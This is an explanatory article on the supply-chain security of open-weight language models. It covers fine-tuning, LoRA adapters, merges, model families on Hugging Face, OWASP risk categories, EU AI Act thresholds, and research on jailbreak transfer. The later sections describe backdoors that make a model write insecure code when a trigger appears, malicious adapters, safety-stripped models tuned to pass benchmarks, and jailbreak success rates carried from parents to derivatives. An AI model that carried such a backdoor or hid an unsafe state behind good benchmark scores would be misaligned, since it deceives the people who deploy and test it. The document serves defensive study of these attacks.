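# Pre-trained and fine-tuned language models as supply chain components: how their security differs

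## How language models are trained, adapted and shared

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Training a capable one from scratch requires many specialised processors and a lot of money, so most organisations use a model that somebody else trained. Some use it as its developer released it. Others use a version that another party has trained further for a narrower job, such as answering medical questions, or do the further training themselves. In security terms, the model is a component from an outside supplier, much like a code library, and the organisation inherits its flaws. Original and modified models carry different risks because of how each is made and distributed.

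### Weights and pre-training

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic, most of it multiplication by large tables of numbers called weights. A small model has a few billion weights, and the largest downloadable models have hundreds of billions or more. The code that does the arithmetic is short by comparison and differs little between models. Two models of the same design can run on identical code even if one is fluent in Korean and the other can barely use it, because they differ in their weights.

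Developers first set the weights by pre-training. The weights start out as random numbers. Software cuts a huge body of text, much of it from the web, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The training program then checks which token really did come next and works out a penalty, known as the loss:

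loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the loss, and makes that small change. It repeats this with the next stretch of text, and large developers train on trillions of tokens this way.

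Pre-training alone produces a base model, which continues text very well but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Its behaviour comes from an enormous number of small adjustments to its weights, not from rules that someone wrote down, and the text that drove those adjustments is too large for any person to have read through.

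### Instruction training and safety training

Most developers train the base model further before they release it. They collect example conversations with good answers, written by people or other models, and run the same next-token procedure on them, which makes a helpful answer the most likely continuation of a request. A later round usually uses comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace this judge with an automatic check and reward any answer that passes. A model trained this way is called an instruct model.

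Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, uses the same tools. The developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the training set, or sets up comparisons that rank a refusal above a compliant answer. It usually also adds harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise the model starts refusing those too. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, so anyone who can change the weights can change that tendency. Companies that run models on their own servers often operate separate filters as well, but these are not included when the weights are shared.

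### Fine-tuning all the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The model being modified is the parent, and the resulting model is the derivative.

In full fine-tuning, the trainer loads the parent's weights and prepares a file of examples, usually prompts paired with the desired answers. A few hundred examples can be enough to change a model's style, but specialist work may take many thousands. The program runs each example through the model and computes the loss as in pre-training, though often only over the answer's tokens. It then adjusts every weight, in smaller steps than in pre-training, to preserve what the model has already learned. After one or a few passes through the file, the trainer saves a complete new set of weights, as large as the parent's.

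The method is simple but takes a lot of memory. For each weight, the usual training software stores the weight itself, a gradient (the direction in which to move it), two running averages and a more precise working copy, which together take about 16 bytes. A model with seven billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes before any training examples are loaded, more than many data-centre processors hold.

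### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of that cost. It leaves the parent's weights frozen and trains a small correction to sit beside them. Take one of the model's tables, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning can move each of those independently. LoRA permits only corrections that are the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

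W′ = W + BA

W′ is the adapted table. A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so their product BA is 4,096 by 4,096, the same size as W, and can be added to it. The trainer chooses the number 8, which is called the rank. Together, A and B contain 8 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W.

Training begins with small random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like its parent. The program runs the examples, computes the loss as before, and adjusts only A and B. When training stops, the trainer saves one such pair for every table chosen for adaptation. (Most LoRA software also multiplies BA by a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts, which changes nothing in the logic.)

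This saving limits the correction to eight independent directions, because A reduces its 4,096 input numbers to eight before B expands them again. That seems to be enough for many tasks. If it isn't, a trainer can raise the rank, which makes the file bigger.

The file is still tiny. A model of about seven billion weights might have 32 layers. If the trainer adapts two tables of this size in each layer, the whole correction has 64 × 65,536 weights, or 4.2 million, and takes up about 8 megabytes at two bytes a weight. This file, called an adapter, works only with its parent, but a company can keep one parent in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer. A trainer can also compute W + BA once for every table and save the sums as ordinary weights. The derivative's list of files then looks like that of any fully fine-tuned model.

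### Merges and quantised copies

A merge is a model made by combining the weights of two or more models without further training. The mainstream methods take a weighted sum of the parent models' matching tables of weights, or something very close to one, as Bin Adil and Aamir explain in *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool that compares models by their weights.

A quantised copy stores each weight at lower precision, often in about four bits instead of sixteen, so the model can run on smaller hardware but loses some accuracy. Bin Adil and Aamir examined a quantised copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. The copy takes up 4.4 gigabytes, compared with roughly 15 for a model of that size at the usual precision.

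### How models reach their users

A developer who wants other people to run a model uploads its weights to a model hub, a public site for sharing models and adapters. Hugging Face is by far the best known. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, call it the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. "Open-weight" means only that the weights are available; the developer may well keep the training data and code private. Anyone who downloads the model can run it offline, examine it, train it further and upload the result under a new name. The developer cannot recall those copies, and correcting the original does not update them.

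Customers who use a model through a hosted interface never receive its weights. The provider runs the model on its own servers, and customers send it text and get text back. The provider can screen inputs and outputs, cut off abusive customers, and fix a fault for everyone at once. It can also replace the model without changing its name, and customers can judge whether it has done so only from the outputs. Many companies sell hosted access to open-weight models, so a hosted model is not necessarily secret.

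A fine-tuning service lets customers further train a model through a hosted interface. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains the model on them using its own machines, and the customer gets a name for calling the resulting model. The customer chooses the data for the last stage of training, but the provider keeps the weights, so the customer cannot copy or inspect them and may not learn whether the provider trained all of them or an adapter.

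*Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a short paper on open security problems, lists three ways to prepare a model: train it from scratch, download it and use it as it is, or download it and fine-tune it. The list is fair for developers who hold the weights, but it omits customers of fine-tuning services, who adapt a model without holding its weights and depend on the provider for nearly every check that a downloader could make alone.

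### What a downloaded model consists of

A model on a hub is a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, which are often split into several pieces. In the common safetensors format, each piece starts with a plain header, followed by the raw numbers. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the header lists the name, number type, shape and position of every table of weights. Quantised copies often use another format, GGUF, made for programs that run models on personal computers.

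Several small files accompany the weights. A configuration file gives the number of layers and the sizes of the tables, and the tokeniser files determine how text is split into tokens. A chat template, written in template code, arranges a conversation into the single block of text that the model expects. The folder usually includes default settings for generating text, and often a model card, where the uploader describes the model and its uses. Some folders also contain program code that the loading software will run on the user's machine, and some older weight formats can hide runnable code. An adapter's folder is smaller and contains the A and B matrices and a configuration file that names the parent model.

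A model can behave differently if its chat template changes, even when its weights stay the same, so a user who checks only the weights has not checked the whole component.

### The supply chain and its links

Software engineers use "supply chain" to mean the whole path by which the work of many suppliers ends up in a finished product. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply the term to language models in their research agenda, *Large Language Model Supply Chain*. They define the chain as a network S = (C, D), where C is a set of components and D is the set of dependencies between them. The components are computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications, and each dependency has a label showing which type affects which. A fault in a dataset can harm the models trained on it (d_DM), a fault in a model can harm the applications built on it (d_MA), and a fault in one model can spread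 to another through further training or merging (d_MM).

An original model depends on its developer's data, tools and computers. A fine-tuned model depends on all of these indirectly, through its parent model, and also on a second dataset, a second set of tools and a second maker. Fine-tuning may repair a fault inherited from the parent, but it does not remove any of the earlier dependencies.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, pay more attention to people in their definition of the chain. It includes stakeholders (those who contribute, consume and administer), upstream artefacts such as data, code and trained models, the supply relationships among these, and the stages of development from data preparation to monitoring. Including stakeholders helps in asking who could have stopped a flaw, though the network of Wang and colleagues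 is more convenient for tracing one. Huang and colleagues also surveyed the literature on risks from 2018 to 2024. They counted 218 papers on artefacts, 11 on the platforms that host and serve them, and 8 on the tools that build them. Much of what researchers know about the chain's security therefore concerns models and data, with comparatively little about the places that store them.

Like a software library, a language model comes from strangers, sits inside other people's products, and can spread a fault widely. The two are checked differently, however. For open-source software, Wang and colleagues list code review, unit tests and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). For language models, they list performance evaluation, bias and privacy assessment, and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to see what it will do. Reviewers can inspect code because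 its instructions are written out, and an expert can take apart even a compiled program instruction by instruction. A file of weights holds billions of numbers rather than instructions. Nobody chose those numbers individually, and reading them does not reveal how the model will answer a given prompt.

The user therefore has to test the model by running it, which covers only the prompts that somebody thought to try. A thousand good answers are weak evidence of how the model will respond to a prompt outside the test set, especially one an attacker chose because no tester would think of it. Researchers who study the inside of models can find some patterns in the weights that correspond to particular behaviours, but they have no equivalent of a code review. The weights do reveal other information. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that uses them to judge which model descends from which,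 without generating any text.

### Poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks

Poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, such as a phrase, a topic or a date. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

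Poisoning and backdoors often occur together, and Hu and colleagues mention poisoned data as one way to get a backdoor into a model. But either can occur without the other. Poisoning may make a model worse at everything without adding a trigger, and an attacker who holds the weights can plant a backdoor directly, without tampering with anyone else's dataset. A jailbreak needs no access to data or weights, so it can work even if all of the model's suppliers were honest. Researchers usually measure all these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

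### Families of models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the fullest account of how open models descend from one another, based on records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The researchers collected each model's metadata (name, date, task, licence, downloads and tags) through the site's programming interface, which lists at most a thousand models at a time. They fetched the text of every available model card separately.

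The family relations come from tags that begin with "base_model", followed by the type of change (fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantisation) and the parent's name. The label can mislead, because the parent may be an instruct model or somebody else's derivative. Each tag links a parent to a derivative, and these links form families. In a family without merges, each model has at most one parent, so the links form a tree. A merge has two or more parents and joins branches together. Merges were much rarer than the other types.

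One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and includes 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from IBM's model, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have recorded derivatives of their own. The remaining 128 models all descend from these two, and one has far more descendants than the other. A person who downloads a model from the last generation relies on IBM and on several uploaders in between, quite possibly without having heard of any of them.

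Laufer and colleagues found that, across the hub, fine-tunes are far more likely than adapters or quantised copies to have further models derived from them, so long lines of descent consist mostly of fine-tunes. Many families have one popular parent, many direct derivatives and few later generations, but some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

They also compared the metadata and model cards of related models. Models from one family were more alike than random pairs, and two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent. Derivatives tend to change in the same direction, listing fewer languages and having shorter cards. The comparison did not examine the weights, so it does not show whether derivatives inherit the parent's behaviour. Only tests on the models themselves can show whether a flaw in the parent survives in a derivative.

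The trees are also incomplete because they contain only the relations that uploaders recorded, and more than 60% of the models on the hub have no parent listed. Different sizes of one release, such as the versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights, count as separate families even though the same team made both. The true families are probably larger than the recorded ones, but the tags alone don't show by how much.

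The hub has grown considerably since that study. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) reports 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 on 28 October 2026. These totals include image, speech and other models as well as language models. Many are built on models from a few developers. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, models built on Alibaba's Qwen family numbered 151,448 in the summer of 2026 and were growing by 180 to 210 a day, while those built on Google's models numbered 82,506. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and versions ready for fine-tuning.

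Modified copies of a model can be downloaded more often than the original. In the October listing, DeepSeek's own upload of its V4.1 Flash model had 117,000 downloads, while a quantised copy from another group, ISTA-DASLab, had 1.38 million. Alibaba's upload of Qwen3.8-27B had 7.52 million, compared with 1.73 million for a community build labelled as uncensored in its name. Download counters record file requests rather than people, and a quantised repository often holds several versions of the same model, so the DeepSeek figures may overstate the quantised copy's relative popularity. Even so, many users evidently run copies altered by someone other than the developer.

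## What counts as pre-trained and what counts as fine-tuned

Writers on language model security use "pre-trained" in at least three ways. Two writers can call the same file "pre-trained" and imply different things about whether it has had safety training. A claim about "flaws in pre-trained models" is therefore hard to use until the reader knows which models the writer meant.

### Three meanings of one word

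In the narrowest sense, a pre-trained model is a base model, with no instruction or safety training. A wider sense includes any model as its developer released it, including instruct models that have had safety training. Some people call any saved weights pre-trained if a user can load them instead of starting from random values. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes LoRA as a way to add "pre-trained layers" to an existing model. By that usage, even an adapter produced by fine-tuning counts as pre-trained.

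The first two senses can turn up in a single paper. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether jailbreaks found on a released model also work on its fine-tuned versions. Its introduction uses the narrow sense when it says that Meta's Llama-3 series comes in "pretrained and instruction-tuned variants". Its formal problem setup, however, assumes a pre-trained model that is already "aligned", meaning that it has had safety training. The experiment needs such a model because a jailbreak must have a refusal to overcome. The paper also discusses vulnerabilities learned during pre-training, but a model that has been through both stages could have picked up a weakness in either. A reader who assumes the narrow sense may blame the raw web text for a weakness that safety training caused or failed to fix.

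Hugging Face's "base_model" tag adds to the confusion because it can refer to an instruct model, which has already been fine-tuned. OWASP similarly uses "pre-trained base model" for the model that an adapter attaches to.

The term "fine-tuned" is no clearer than "pre-trained". *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning broadly enough to include the developer's own safety training and its training on human comparisons. Meta's instruct version of Llama-3 is a fine-tuned model by that definition, but it would be a pre-trained one in Tan and colleagues' formal setup.

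### A definition by role

A pre-trained model is one that reaches a given user as its original developer released it, with or without safety training. A fine-tuned model is one that somebody has trained further since that release. For a given change to a model's weights, the model before the change is upstream and the model after it is downstream.

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Meta's instruct model to answer medical questions, and a hospital downloads the result and trains it again on its own letters. The firm's model is downstream of Meta's and upstream of the hospital's. The file doesn't change when the hospital downloads it, so whether we call the model upstream or downstream depends on which change and which user we're asking about. The same is true of most models in the middle of a family tree.

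I think most security questions turn on this position more than on the training method.

A model's place in the supply chain determines who could have introduced a flaw, who else has a copy of the weights, and who can fix them. An attacker probably can't obtain a hospital's private model, but can download the models it was built from and practise attacks on those. The attacker has this advantage because those earlier models are public, whatever training they have had.

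A drawback of this definition is that a model's role does not show whether it refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues address this by using "base" and "instruct" for the model's state, and separate terms for whether an attack or defence comes before, during or after fine-tuning. They warn that the same method can work differently on base and instruct models. An accurate description of a component therefore needs both its place in the supply chain and the training it has had. For example, "Llama-3 instruct, as Meta released it" includes both, while "a pre-trained Llama" includes neither.

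### Hard cases

The role definition is useful only if it classifies unusual models sensibly. For each of these models, a user needs to know who last changed the weights and which safety tests still apply. A safety test is evidence about the exact weights tested. After someone changes those weights, only new tests can show how closely the changed model matches the one originally tested.

**A developer's own instruct model** counts as pre-trained for anyone downstream, because the developer made every change, including the safety training. The developer's tests apply in full if the developer ran them on the released version of that model. They do not apply to any base version released alongside it, so a company that downloads the base version and does its own instruction training also has to do its own safety testing.

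**Continued pre-training.** The hospital might train an open model on 100 billion tokens of medical text, using the same next-token procedure as the developer. The method is pre-training, but the result is a derivative because the hospital has changed a released model, and the developer's tests no longer cover it. This matters most if the hospital started from an instruct model, since ordinary medical text contains few examples of refusals.

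A **quantised copy** is a derivative of the original model, but not a fine-tuned one. It is made by rounding nearly every weight, usually with little or no training. The developer's test results for the original are probably a better guide to a quantised copy than to a model that has had new training, because quantisation aims to reproduce the original's behaviour. Those results still come from different weights, unless the developer also tested the quantised version.

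When someone merges two fine-tuned models, that person makes the last change to the weights, perhaps without having seen any of the training data. Each fine-tuner may have tested their own model carefully, but neither tested the merged model, so their results are only background for assessing it.

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on answers generated by another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are not copied into the student. If the student began as a downloaded model, that model is its parent, and the teacher is a source of training data. A student may be named after its teacher, but the teacher's safety tests do not apply to it, and its parent's tests stopped applying when the training began.

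**An adapter shipped alone** contains the extra weights its maker trained, and the user completes the change by attaching them to the parent. Any tests the maker ran apply only to the adapter attached to a specific version of the parent at a specific precision. A user who attaches it to a quantised copy or a newer version may be running a combination that nobody has tested.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, the provider changes the weights using the customer's examples. The provider's published tests cover the model before fine-tuning. The provider may also test the tuned version, but the customer has to trust what the provider reports or test the model's outputs.

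### How OWASP divides the risks

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, ranked the supply chain third in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The entry describes nine risks, some of them familiar from ordinary software, such as outdated components and unclear licences. Others concern the models themselves, and OWASP treats pre-trained models, adapters and shared services separately.

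OWASP warns that inspecting a pre-trained model's file offers little assurance that the model is safe. The weights may contain biases or backdoors that the hub's safety checks missed, and these can come from poisoned data or direct edits to the weights. OWASP lists weak provenance as a separate risk because a model card doesn't guarantee where a model came from, and an attacker can take over a supplier's account or open one with a similar name.

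A small malicious adapter can compromise a sound parent model. According to OWASP, this can happen when someone includes the adapter in a merge, or when a company's serving software downloads it and applies it to a model already in use. In the second case, the company could check its main model thoroughly and still end up running an altered version of it.

The shared services are sites and automated tools that merge models or convert them between file formats. An attacker who compromises such a service can alter the models it processes, even if the original developer and the user have been careful. OWASP cites research by the security company HiddenLayer that describes an attack on a conversion service. OWASP also warns that attackers can use merging to get around reviews.

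This division depends more on how a component arrives than on the history of its weights. None of the nine risks is specifically about a fully fine-tuned model from a third party, although one of OWASP's example scenarios describes one. In that scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove safety features, makes sure that it scores well on safety benchmarks, and uploads it. A user who downloads it gets an ordinary folder of weights and would probably look under "pre-trained". Similarly, an attacker can add a malicious adapter's correction to the parent's weights and save the result. The merged model behaves the same as the parent and adapter used together, but its risks now fall under pre-trained models instead of adapters. The categories work well as a checklist for someone receiving files, but that person still has to ask what happened to the weights before they arrived.

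OWASP (2026) dates the newer edition 3 August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, the supply chain entry has dropped to fourth place and includes "artifact-trust failure". The entry on data and model poisoning, now fifth, also covers subverting models through fine-tuning, so both entries are relevant to anyone assessing a fine-tuned model from an outside supplier. The ranks are a poor guide to how dangerous each risk is for a given user, since Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners supplied three-quarters of the weighting and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents supplied the rest.

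### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

The European Union has had to draw a similar line in law. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do many kinds of task. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model also becomes a provider.

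Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. "Systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most advanced models, a class that the EU AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

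Because a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission uses training compute, the number of operations spent on training, as an indicative criterion. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Some modifiers don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. For them, the Commission substitutes a fixed value:

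- If the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Otherwise, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³.

The Commission's annex includes a common approximation for estimating these amounts:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

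Parameters are the model's weights. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. A company that fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens uses 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. It would need to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

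The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out. For full fine-tuning, the modifier therefore meets the criterion by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means more than 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed limit with less data.

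The hospital with 100 billion tokens of medical text would use 4.8 × 10²¹ operations on this model, a fiftieth of the threshold. If it did not know how much compute the developer had used, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² would apply, which it would cross at about 700 billion tokens. The fallback is about seven times stricter in this example, but the hospital is still well below it. The hospital would have exceeded the fixed threshold of around 3 × 10²¹ in an earlier draft, which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes in *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*.

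A modifier who crosses the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, but these need to cover only the modification and its data. The duties are wider for a model with systemic risk, whose modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. Anyone who releases a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce it. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026.

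The Commission also treats hard cases largely according to who changes the model. It considers later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, part of the same model's lifecycle, and treats changes by another company separately. When a model is fine-tuned through an interface, the Commission would decide case by case who the modifier is. Control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often suggest that the modifier is the company running the service.

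The compute approach is harder to apply to merged and distilled models. A provider estimating a merged model's cumulative compute has to include the compute used to train all the weights that went into it, although merging itself takes very little. The section on modifiers does not explain how this applies to an outsider who merges two finished models. For a distilled model, the provider leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private training examples, including rejected ones. If the teacher generated 100 answers and the provider kept 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

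### Does compute measure the right thing?

Compute is a poor measure of how much a change to a model affects its security. Editing a few weights, rounding them or merging two models takes almost no compute, and even a short fine-tuning run can weaken a model's refusals. A very long run on well-chosen text might do less harm. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, neither of which is the same as resistance to attack.

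The European Commission can reasonably reply that the rule allocates duties and does not measure risk. Many people need to know whether they owe regulators any documents, and they can estimate compute before they start modifying a model. Hugging Face hosts about three million models, many of them small modifications by individuals. If every adapter made its author a provider, there would be a great deal of paperwork, much of it from people with little to report. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

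That is a good defence of the threshold as an administrative rule. But the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and someone who strips the safety training from one of the most advanced open models might cause such a change with very little compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could presumably still treat that person as a provider, but the FAQ presents the figure as decisive.

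For models without systemic risk, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require anyone to repeat the safety tests after a small fine-tune. A company that fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens has no duties as a model provider, and the original developer does not have to test what the company made. Other parts of the Act may apply to a product built on the model, but a buyer still needs to ask the supplier whether anyone repeated the tests.

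## Which flaws pass from a pre-trained model to its fine-tuned versions

When a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data, some of the model's flaws may disappear while others survive. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they train on new material, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have tried to use it to remove backdoors. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes clean fine-tuning as a common defence but reports that it fails against pre-trained models altered to capture their users' fine-tuning data. Other experiments have had mixed results. An attacker can also prepare a flaw that appears only after somebody fine-tunes the model.

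### Why clean data can leave a flaw alone

Suppose a parent model writes safe code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it writes insecure code. If the phrase never appears in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning never tests the model's response to it, so the loss doesn't penalise the insecure code.

The backdoor can still change, because the same weights serve many purposes and the training moves them anyway. A little calculus gives the size of this side effect. Let g_clean be the gradient of the loss on the clean examples. Let g_backdoor be the gradient of the loss on the planted behaviour, which is low as long as the trigger works reliably. One training step moves the weights by −η × g_clean, where η is the step size. For a small step:

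change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the clean examples and the backdoor depend on unrelated combinations of weights, the dot product is near zero and clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged. If it is negative, each clean step raises the backdoor loss, so the backdoor fades. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

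*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on backdoor removal by Gu and colleagues, which treats the normal task and the backdoor as two separate tasks. In their account, the model unlearns the backdoor only if the updates for the two tasks conflict.

The formula covers one small step of the simplest kind of training. A real run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way, so nobody can predict the final result from a single measurement. But the formula shows why a user who knows the data is clean still can't tell whether a backdoor will survive. That depends on the direction in which the data pushes the weights, which the user can't calculate without knowing the trigger.

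Flaws that nobody planted can survive fine-tuning for the same reason. Safety training covers the kinds of harmful request that the developer thought of, and a jailbreak works because it falls outside them. A file of medical questions contains no jailbreaks either, so fine-tuning on it is not particularly likely to make the model resist them.

### Jailbreaks that work on parent and derivative

Tan and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks that work on a pre-trained model also work on its fine-tuned versions. They assumed an attacker who has a copy of a released pre-trained model and knows that a company has fine-tuned it, but knows nothing about the company's data or training settings. The attacker also can't send any test prompts to the company's model.

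The researchers took eight instruct models with about 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each on five public datasets of 8,000 to 80,000 examples: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics. Each run adjusted all the weights in one pass through the data. They then built attack prompts for 100 harmful requests and measured the share that worked on both the parent and the derivative, which they call the transfer success rate.

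They also sent the models harmful requests without a jailbreak. The pre-trained models and their fine-tuned versions refused nearly all of them, so the fine-tuned models still had refusals for the jailbreaks to bypass.

The table gives average success rates over each parent's five derivatives. The existing attack is a well-known automated method for finding jailbreaks, and Tan and colleagues designed the new one to carry over from a parent to its derivatives.

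| Parent | Existing attack, run on the derivative itself | Existing attack, run on the parent | New attack, run on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
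| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

With the existing method, an attacker who has only the parent succeeds between a third and a little over half as often as one who has the derivative's weights. With the new method, an attacker who has only the parent does better than one who uses the existing method with full access to the derivative, although a different attack with full access beat the new method on four of the eight parents. Keeping the derivative's weights private therefore protects it less than a company might expect.

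These figures alone don't show that the weakness is inherited, because a good jailbreak might work on any model. To check, Tan and colleagues also tried prompts made on unrelated parents. With the existing method, prompts from a derivative's own parent transferred significantly better in every setting. One of their comparison attacks used prompts developed on Llama-2 7B and on Vicuna 7B, another open model. These succeeded 40.2% of the time against derivatives of Llama-2 7B, and between 0.6% and 21.8% of the time against derivatives of the other seven parents, with an average of about 9%. The lowest figure was for derivatives of Llama-2 13B, which comes from the same release as Llama-2 7B. That suggests the weakness depends more on a particular set of weights than on a developer's methods, although the 13B model's derivatives also resisted direct attack best.

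With the new attack, prompts built on the wrong parent often succeeded more than 60% of the time, and prompts built on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's derivatives than on Qwen's own. Prompts built on Llama-2 13B did worse, averaging about 37% on derivatives of other parents. The true parent was usually the best model to build prompts on, but part of what the new attack exploits seems to be common to instruct models in general. A company that conceals which parent it used would hinder the weaker attack considerably, but would hinder this stronger one less.

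The company's fine-tuning method also makes little difference. On the general-instruction dataset, the new attack's success rate averaged 75% across the eight parents after full fine-tuning and 77% after LoRA. Quantising the derivative left the average at 74% to 76%. A further round of training on human comparisons lowered it to 67%, the largest drop among these variations. For smaller parents, with 1 to 3 billion weights, success rates ranged from 58% to 85% depending on the model and dataset.

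For two parents with 70 billion weights, the rates were 52% to 64%. Tan and colleagues used only LoRA at that size, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the derivatives closer to their parents than full fine-tuning would have. All the training in the study was light. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes on one Llama-2 derivative had little effect, but no run came close to the hospital's 100 billion tokens of continued pre-training. A model trained that much might well lose more of its parent's weaknesses.

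### Signs of inheritance inside the parent

As a prompt passes through a model, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called the hidden state. Tan and colleagues tested whether they could use the parent's hidden states to predict which jailbreaks would also work on its derivatives. They collected prompts that worked on the parent, recorded the hidden states, and noted which prompts also worked on the derivatives. They then trained a linear classifier, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, to identify the prompts that transferred. They trained it on data from four derivatives and tested its predictions on the fifth.

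For Llama-2 7B, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off at about 75% or slightly higher from the 15th layer. Accuracy held up when the fifth derivative was the one trained on mathematics, although none of the other four had been. So the parent contains enough information to predict transfer fairly well without examining the derivative.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that safety training acts mainly on a limited region of the model's internal space, and harmless fine-tuning leaves that region mostly intact. A prompt that pushes the pre-trained model out of this region will therefore usually push its fine-tuned versions out too. A classifier shows only a correlation, and a quarter of its predictions may be wrong. The attack adds some support, because it steers prompts in the directions the classifier found, and those prompts transferred far more often.

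### A defence that disguises the parent

Common defences did little against the new attack. A filter for unnatural prompts had no effect because the attack's prompts read like ordinary text. Mixing harmful requests and refusals into the fine-tuning data, as some fine-tuners do, reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 52% on Gemma's derivatives, but only from 70% to 67% on those of Llama-2 7B.

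Tan and colleagues propose that, before fine-tuning, the company make a secret change to the parent's weights that leaves every output the same. One part of the change shuffles the model's internal units and reorders their connections to match. Another rescales numbers that the model later multiplies together, keeping their product the same, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both give 24. The company then fine-tunes the disguised parent as usual. An attacker who practises on the public parent is therefore using a model whose internals are arranged differently from those of the fine-tuned version.

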